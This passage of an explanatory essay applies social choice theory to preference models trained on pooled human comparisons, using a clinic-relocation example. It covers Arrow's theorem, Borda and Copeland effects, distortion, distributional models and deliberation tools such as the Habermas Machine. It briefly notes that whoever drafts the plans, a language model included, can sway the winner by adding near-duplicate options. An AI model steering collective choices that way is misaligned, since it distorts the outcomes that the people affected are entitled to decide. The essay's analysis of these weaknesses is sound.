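The model ranks B first and predicts that people would choose B over A about 58% of the time, although 60% of them choose A. More data would not correct this, because the error comes from giving each plan a single score. B wins every comparison with C, which raises its score, while A loses 40% of its comparisons with C.

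If the manager notices that C is dominated and leaves it out before collecting comparisons, only A and B are compared, and A wins. Leaving out a plan that nobody would choose has changed the winner. Removing C after training would not change the winner, because the model would already have learned its scores for A and B.

The result also depends on how often she asks about each pair. If people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, the fitted model puts A first even with C included. Adding a slightly worse copy of A has the same effect. With these four plans and equal numbers of comparisons, A wins 73% of its comparisons and B wins 60%. Whoever drafts the plans for the training comparisons can therefore influence the winner by adding slightly worse versions of a favourite. A language model might do this by accident, since its drafts tend to resemble each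 other.

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Those people also prefer C, the inferior version of B, to A. The comparisons with C are very weak evidence of how strongly people feel, including whether these people strongly dislike A, because C is so similar to B that anyone who prefers B to A by more than a little will also rank C above A.

### Arrow's theorem

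In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty does not come from one badly chosen method. He considered methods that take everyone's ranking of some alternatives and produce a collective ranking, and he set five conditions:

- The method works for any combination of consistent individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
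- If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too (weak Pareto).
- There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three alternatives. The theorem already assumes that everyone's rankings are known, so better prediction would not change the result.

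Each familiar method breaks at least one condition. Majority voting on pairs of plans, for example, can produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with such a case. If one person ranks three plans A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever plan the manager picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

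The fitted preference model avoids cycles because scores always form a ranking, but it breaks the last condition. Suppose the 40% who ranked the plans B, C, A now rank them B, A, C. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, but A now wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the model now puts A ahead of B.

The chance of a cycle depends on the number of plans and on how people rank them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of people giving comparisons grows. That can't hold for every set of plans, because with three plans and random rankings the chance levels off at about 9%. With dozens of plans, a cycle among some of them is much more likely, though it may involve only plans that nobody would pick. Majority preferences can't cycle if the clinic's plans differ only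 in how long it closes and each person likes a plan less the further its closure is from their ideal length.

Arrow also considered only methods that use people's rankings and ignore how strongly they feel, but strength of feeling can change which option has the highest average rating. Suppose the 60% rate A, B and C at 10, 9 and 8 out of 10, and the 40% rate them at 0, 10 and 9. B then has a higher average than A, 9.4 to 6. If the 60% instead rate them at 10, 2 and 1, and the 40% at 8, 10 and 9, everyone's ranking stays the same, but A has the higher average, 9.2 to 5.2.

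A preference model could learn to predict ratings in addition to rankings, and Arrow's theorem need not apply to methods that use ratings. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. A nurse who gives her favourite plan a 10 may care less about it than a patient who never rates anything above 7. The manager can decide to count the same rating equally from both, but she would be deciding how much each person counts, and she would still have to decide that if the model predicted their ratings perfectly.

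### What a preference model does with disagreement

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons to train one model is using a voting method, usually without having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard training ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair of options is compared equally often, and that the model can give each option any score. In the example above, the plans' average shares of 60%, 70% and 20% put them in the same order as the fitted scores.

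A small change in how developers prepare the data can replace the Borda count with a different rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's answer. The trained model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. The clinic's model would put A first if the manager recorded majorities and B first if she recorded every vote. A developer might regard this choice as a technical detail of cleaning up noisy data.

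The Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely rank B last of the three plans, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, C wins 50% and B wins 40%, so A is chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who supply comparisons for chatbots have the same incentive to misreport.

They also give an example of a minority losing out. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on comparisons from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most customers a little reading, but it may prevent poorer students from finding out how they could afford college.

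Standard training can produce a preference model that scores one option above another that everyone prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear preference models, which describe each option by a fixed list of features and score it by a weighted sum. This corresponds to taking a trained language model and fitting only a final layer. The result holds for the usual training method and a wide family of similar ones. The model can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences that it could have represented.

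A version of their construction for the clinic goes as follows. Three plans differ in how many evenings a week the clinic opens and how many minibuses it runs for patients:

- Plan P has three evenings and two minibuses.
- Plan Q has two evenings and two minibuses.
- Plan R has one evening and one minibus.

Patients supply 60% of the comparisons and value an extra evening and an extra minibus equally, so they rank the plans P, Q, R. Staff supply the other 40%, want fewer evenings and don't care about minibuses, so they rank the plans R, Q, P. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, and the model can produce them by giving points for evenings and none for minibuses.

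Suppose the comparison also includes a slightly altered copy of each plan. The altered R finishes its evening session a few minutes earlier and runs its minibus for somewhat longer. Staff prefer the earlier finish and patients prefer the extra transport, so everyone prefers it to the original R. The model scores it lower because it has fewer evening minutes. The two versions of R differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss, and the much larger differences between P, Q and R determine the model's weights.

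Larger models do not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that a model can still go against unanimous preferences when its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a small neural network of any fixed width. They also found that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimous preferences, though not always majority ones, if the differences between compared plans are all the same size and occur equally often in every direction. For the clinic, this would mean asking people to compare plans that differ only in transport as often as plans that differ only in opening hours.

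These proofs show that such failures can happen but don't measure how common they are. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) counted them in real preference data that recorded who made each judgment. They trained a linear model with an explicit penalty for contradicting a unanimous or majority preference. It made 16% fewer of these contradictions than a linear model with standard training, so most of them remained. Some may be unavoidable, because a linear model's weighted sum of a few features cannot produce every ranking.

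### How much people can lose

Pooled comparisons can also lead to a plan with a lower average benefit. Suppose the clinic can use upstairs or ground-floor rooms during the move. For 85% of patients, the upstairs rooms are slightly better, with a benefit of 0.1 compared with 0 for the ground floor. The other 15% can't climb the stairs, so they get a benefit of 1 from the ground-floor rooms and 0 from the upstairs rooms. In a comparison, 85% of patients would choose upstairs, but the average benefit is 0.085 upstairs and 0.15 on the ground floor.

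β measures how closely people's choices follow these values. With β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, while someone who sees a difference of only 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. Patients would then choose the upstairs rooms in 53% of comparisons. A model that predicted this figure perfectly would rank the upstairs rooms higher, although their average benefit is little more than half that of the other option.

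Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that a method actually delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so any method will, in some population, deliver at most about 40% of the best possible average. Comparisons from many people do not contain enough information about how strongly each of them feels.

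Some methods do worse than this minimum. When β is large, the Borda count has a distortion of at least about β, or roughly twice the minimum. Training usually must also keep the new model close to the original one. Under that constraint, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and in some conditions it has no upper limit.

Gölz and colleagues found that another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum when β is large. It keeps the pairwise preferences instead of turning them into scores, and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. If the majority preferences between three plans form a balanced cycle, it gives each plan a one-in-three chance. Choosing at random makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but a clinic that moves once would be drawing lots, which is impartial but may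 not satisfy the people who lose.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show who has influence when developers pool comparisons. They prove that a model with standard training benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a much simpler procedure that, for each question, randomly picks one of the people who supplied comparisons and gives that person's answer. People who supplied more comparisons are more likely to be picked. If the clinic's receptionists made 300 of its 400 comparisons, they would have three-quarters of the influence, although nobody decided that they should. The result assumes that people's values are a weighted sum of the model's features, that the system meets the same questions in use as in training, and that the model answers with the probabilities it has learned.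 A system that instead always takes the highest-scoring plan can treat the minority worse.

The same paper offers a way to protect people who would lose badly. The developer maximises average benefit while keeping everyone's benefit at or above a chosen floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this amounts to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under standard training, and even under a method that maximised average benefit, some of these people did worse than if a coin toss had decided between the answers. A floor prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because accommodating a small number of people greatly reduced the benefit to others.

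They did not find the worst theoretical losses in that data or in three other datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donation and driverless-car dilemmas. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what was better but differed in how strongly they felt. The worst cases may therefore be rare, but a manager whose plans include upstairs rooms faces a mild version of one.

### Separate models for separate groups

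A developer can train a separate preference model for each group instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. The manager would then see that the upstairs rooms score well with most patients and terribly with those who can't climb stairs. Halpern and colleagues describe how a system can use such models to show people one option for each viewpoint, combine the viewpoints in a single statement, or give each user the answers that suit them.

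A chatbot can accommodate different preferences by giving one person brief replies and another long ones, though Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that this may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalization doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same decision. The clinic has to move on a single day, even if the nurses prefer Friday and the doctors prefer Monday.

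Somebody also has to define the groups. If the manager trains one model for each age group, patients who can't climb stairs will be a minority in every group, and each model will favour the upstairs rooms. *Distributional Preference Learning* offers a partial solution that does not require groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range signals that people's judgments conflict.

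The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A standard model trained on both sets preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of a set of prompts written to trick chatbots. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, the figure for one version fell to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points below the standard model's. A manager could judge plans the same way, so that terrible scores from a few patients would count heavily. She would still have to decide how near the bottom to look, which determines how small a group can block a plan.

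Asking each person more questions also helps the manager understand the conflict. If half of patients prefer one plan and half prefer another, she can't tell from one answer each whether they all barely care or are bitterly divided. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is, under fairly mild conditions. So the manager should record who made each comparison and ask everyone about several pairs. She would then understand the conflict much better, but she would still have to resolve it.

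### Choosing the voting rule openly

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. If training on pooled comparisons amounts to a vote, developers can at least choose the voting rule deliberately and disclose it.

Ge and colleagues designed such a rule for linear models. It fills the collective ranking from the top, considering options in order of how many head-to-head majority votes they win. An option gets the next place only if some linear model could put it there while respecting every unanimous preference. The final ranking matches the majority's whenever the majority has one that a linear model can represent. But the rule assumes that a linear model can represent each person's ranking, which may not be true of real people.

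Arrow's theorem still applies, so any such rule must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. For the three moving plans, a rule based on majority contests and a count of first choices both pick A, while the Borda count and a rule that chooses the plan the fewest people rank last both pick B. There are reasonable arguments for each of these four rules.

This gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the rule, especially if they see the predictions first. A manager who prefers B and already knows how everyone ranks the plans can announce that the clinic will use the Borda count, and she will sound fair. The more accurate the model, the more reliably she can do this. She should therefore commit to a rule, and to a way of deciding which plans go on the list, before she looks at any predictions.

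Another option is to pick one person at random and follow their ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody can gain from lying under this rule. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so in the stairs example it has an 85% chance of selecting the upstairs rooms. They proved that the loss in average benefit has no upper limit. The worst case arises when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose.

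### Agreed standards in place of combined preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject combining everyone's preferences into one objective. They object that combined preferences may not match what is good for people or morally acceptable, that optimising them is computationally intractable, and that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They also argue that developers confuse judgments about a particular standard with overall preferences. A person who marks one reply as less harmful than another may still prefer the other reply overall.

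Before seeing any plans, representatives of the clinic's patients and staff might agree that every patient must be able to reach a doctor and that nobody should work more than two weekends in a row. People who want different plans can often agree on standards like these, partly because they don't yet know which plans each standard will rule out. A critic model can then check every plan against the agreed standards.

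The parties to a negotiation may fail to agree, and then someone needs the authority to act without an agreement. If every party has a veto, those who are content with the old building can block any move. The nurses may have a union to negotiate for them, while patients with poor English or no fixed address may have nobody. Even if the parties agree on standards, both A and B could meet all of them, and the manager would still have to choose, though from a shorter list and with less at stake.

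### Statements chosen by predicted support

Preference models can also help people reach agreement. Halpern and colleagues mention two such lines of work, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice.

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. It works with small groups on a political or social question in the following steps.

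1. Each participant writes down their own opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A preference model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that participant wrote.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings. It picks the draft that wins every majority contest if there is one, and has a procedure for breaking cycles.
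5. The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms. The system uses these to draft new statements and holds another predicted vote.

Across trials with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion. The best statements reflected dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

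This design uses prediction more safely than most. The model predicts the votes, but participants then read the result and can object, so they have a chance to catch its mistakes. The voting rule is also explicit. But 56% is a modest lead over human mediators, and a statement most people accept may not settle anything. Patients and nurses might both endorse "the move should disrupt care as little as possible" while still disagreeing about evening opening. Selecting for broad support can favor vague wording, so the manager should ask for statements that name a plan or rule one out.

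Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, aims to represent disagreement instead of finding one common position. A language model writes statements for particular sets of participants and predicts how strongly each participant would agree with them. The procedure then chooses, say, five statements for 100 people and assigns each person to one. If the model's answers are accurate, then for any group of 20, no other statement would have satisfied all 20 to a given level while their assigned statements all fell short of it. A minority that shares a view and makes up a fifth of the participants therefore can't be left entirely unrepresented. In a trial with 100 US residents, most felt well represented by five statements.

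The method could give the clinic manager a fair summary of opinion, including the views of patients who can't climb stairs if there are enough of them. But with five statements, a group that makes up 15% of patients is slightly too small for the guarantee to cover. Covering it would take seven statements, so the length of the list affects which groups are sure to be represented. The manager would still have to choose among the positions on the list, since only one plan can go ahead.

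### Fairness, rights and authority

Prediction alone is not enough to settle the choice between upstairs and ground-floor rooms. A model can estimate how many patients can't climb the stairs, how much the others would like the upstairs rooms, and how many people would complain. By asking careful questions, the manager might also learn what each person would give up to get their way. Better data and models would improve all these answers, and the manager could check many of them against what people later say and do.

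How much the mild preference of 85% of patients should count against the access of the other 15% is a question of fairness. The average, the floor and the majority vote each give a different answer. People can argue for one of these answers, and a model can predict which one most patients would support, but using that prediction to decide would let the majority choose how the minority is treated.

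Some claims should not be weighed against preferences. If patients have a right to treatment whether or not they can climb stairs, the upstairs plan is unacceptable unless there is another way to treat those who can't, and raising its approval from 85% to 99% of patients would not change that. The plan to cancel the appointments of people who won't complain is unacceptable for the same reason. The manager should apply such limits before anyone scores the plans, because otherwise a high enough score on everything else could outweigh them.

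Perfect prediction also doesn't settle who may decide. Someone has to choose who counts as "everyone concerned", which might include people who live beside the new building or patients who have yet to register, and someone has to set the floors and weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and they leave open who that should be, as a question of governance. A model might predict with perfect accuracy that the nurses would agree to work three weekends in a row, but if their contract requires their consent, the manager still has to ask them.
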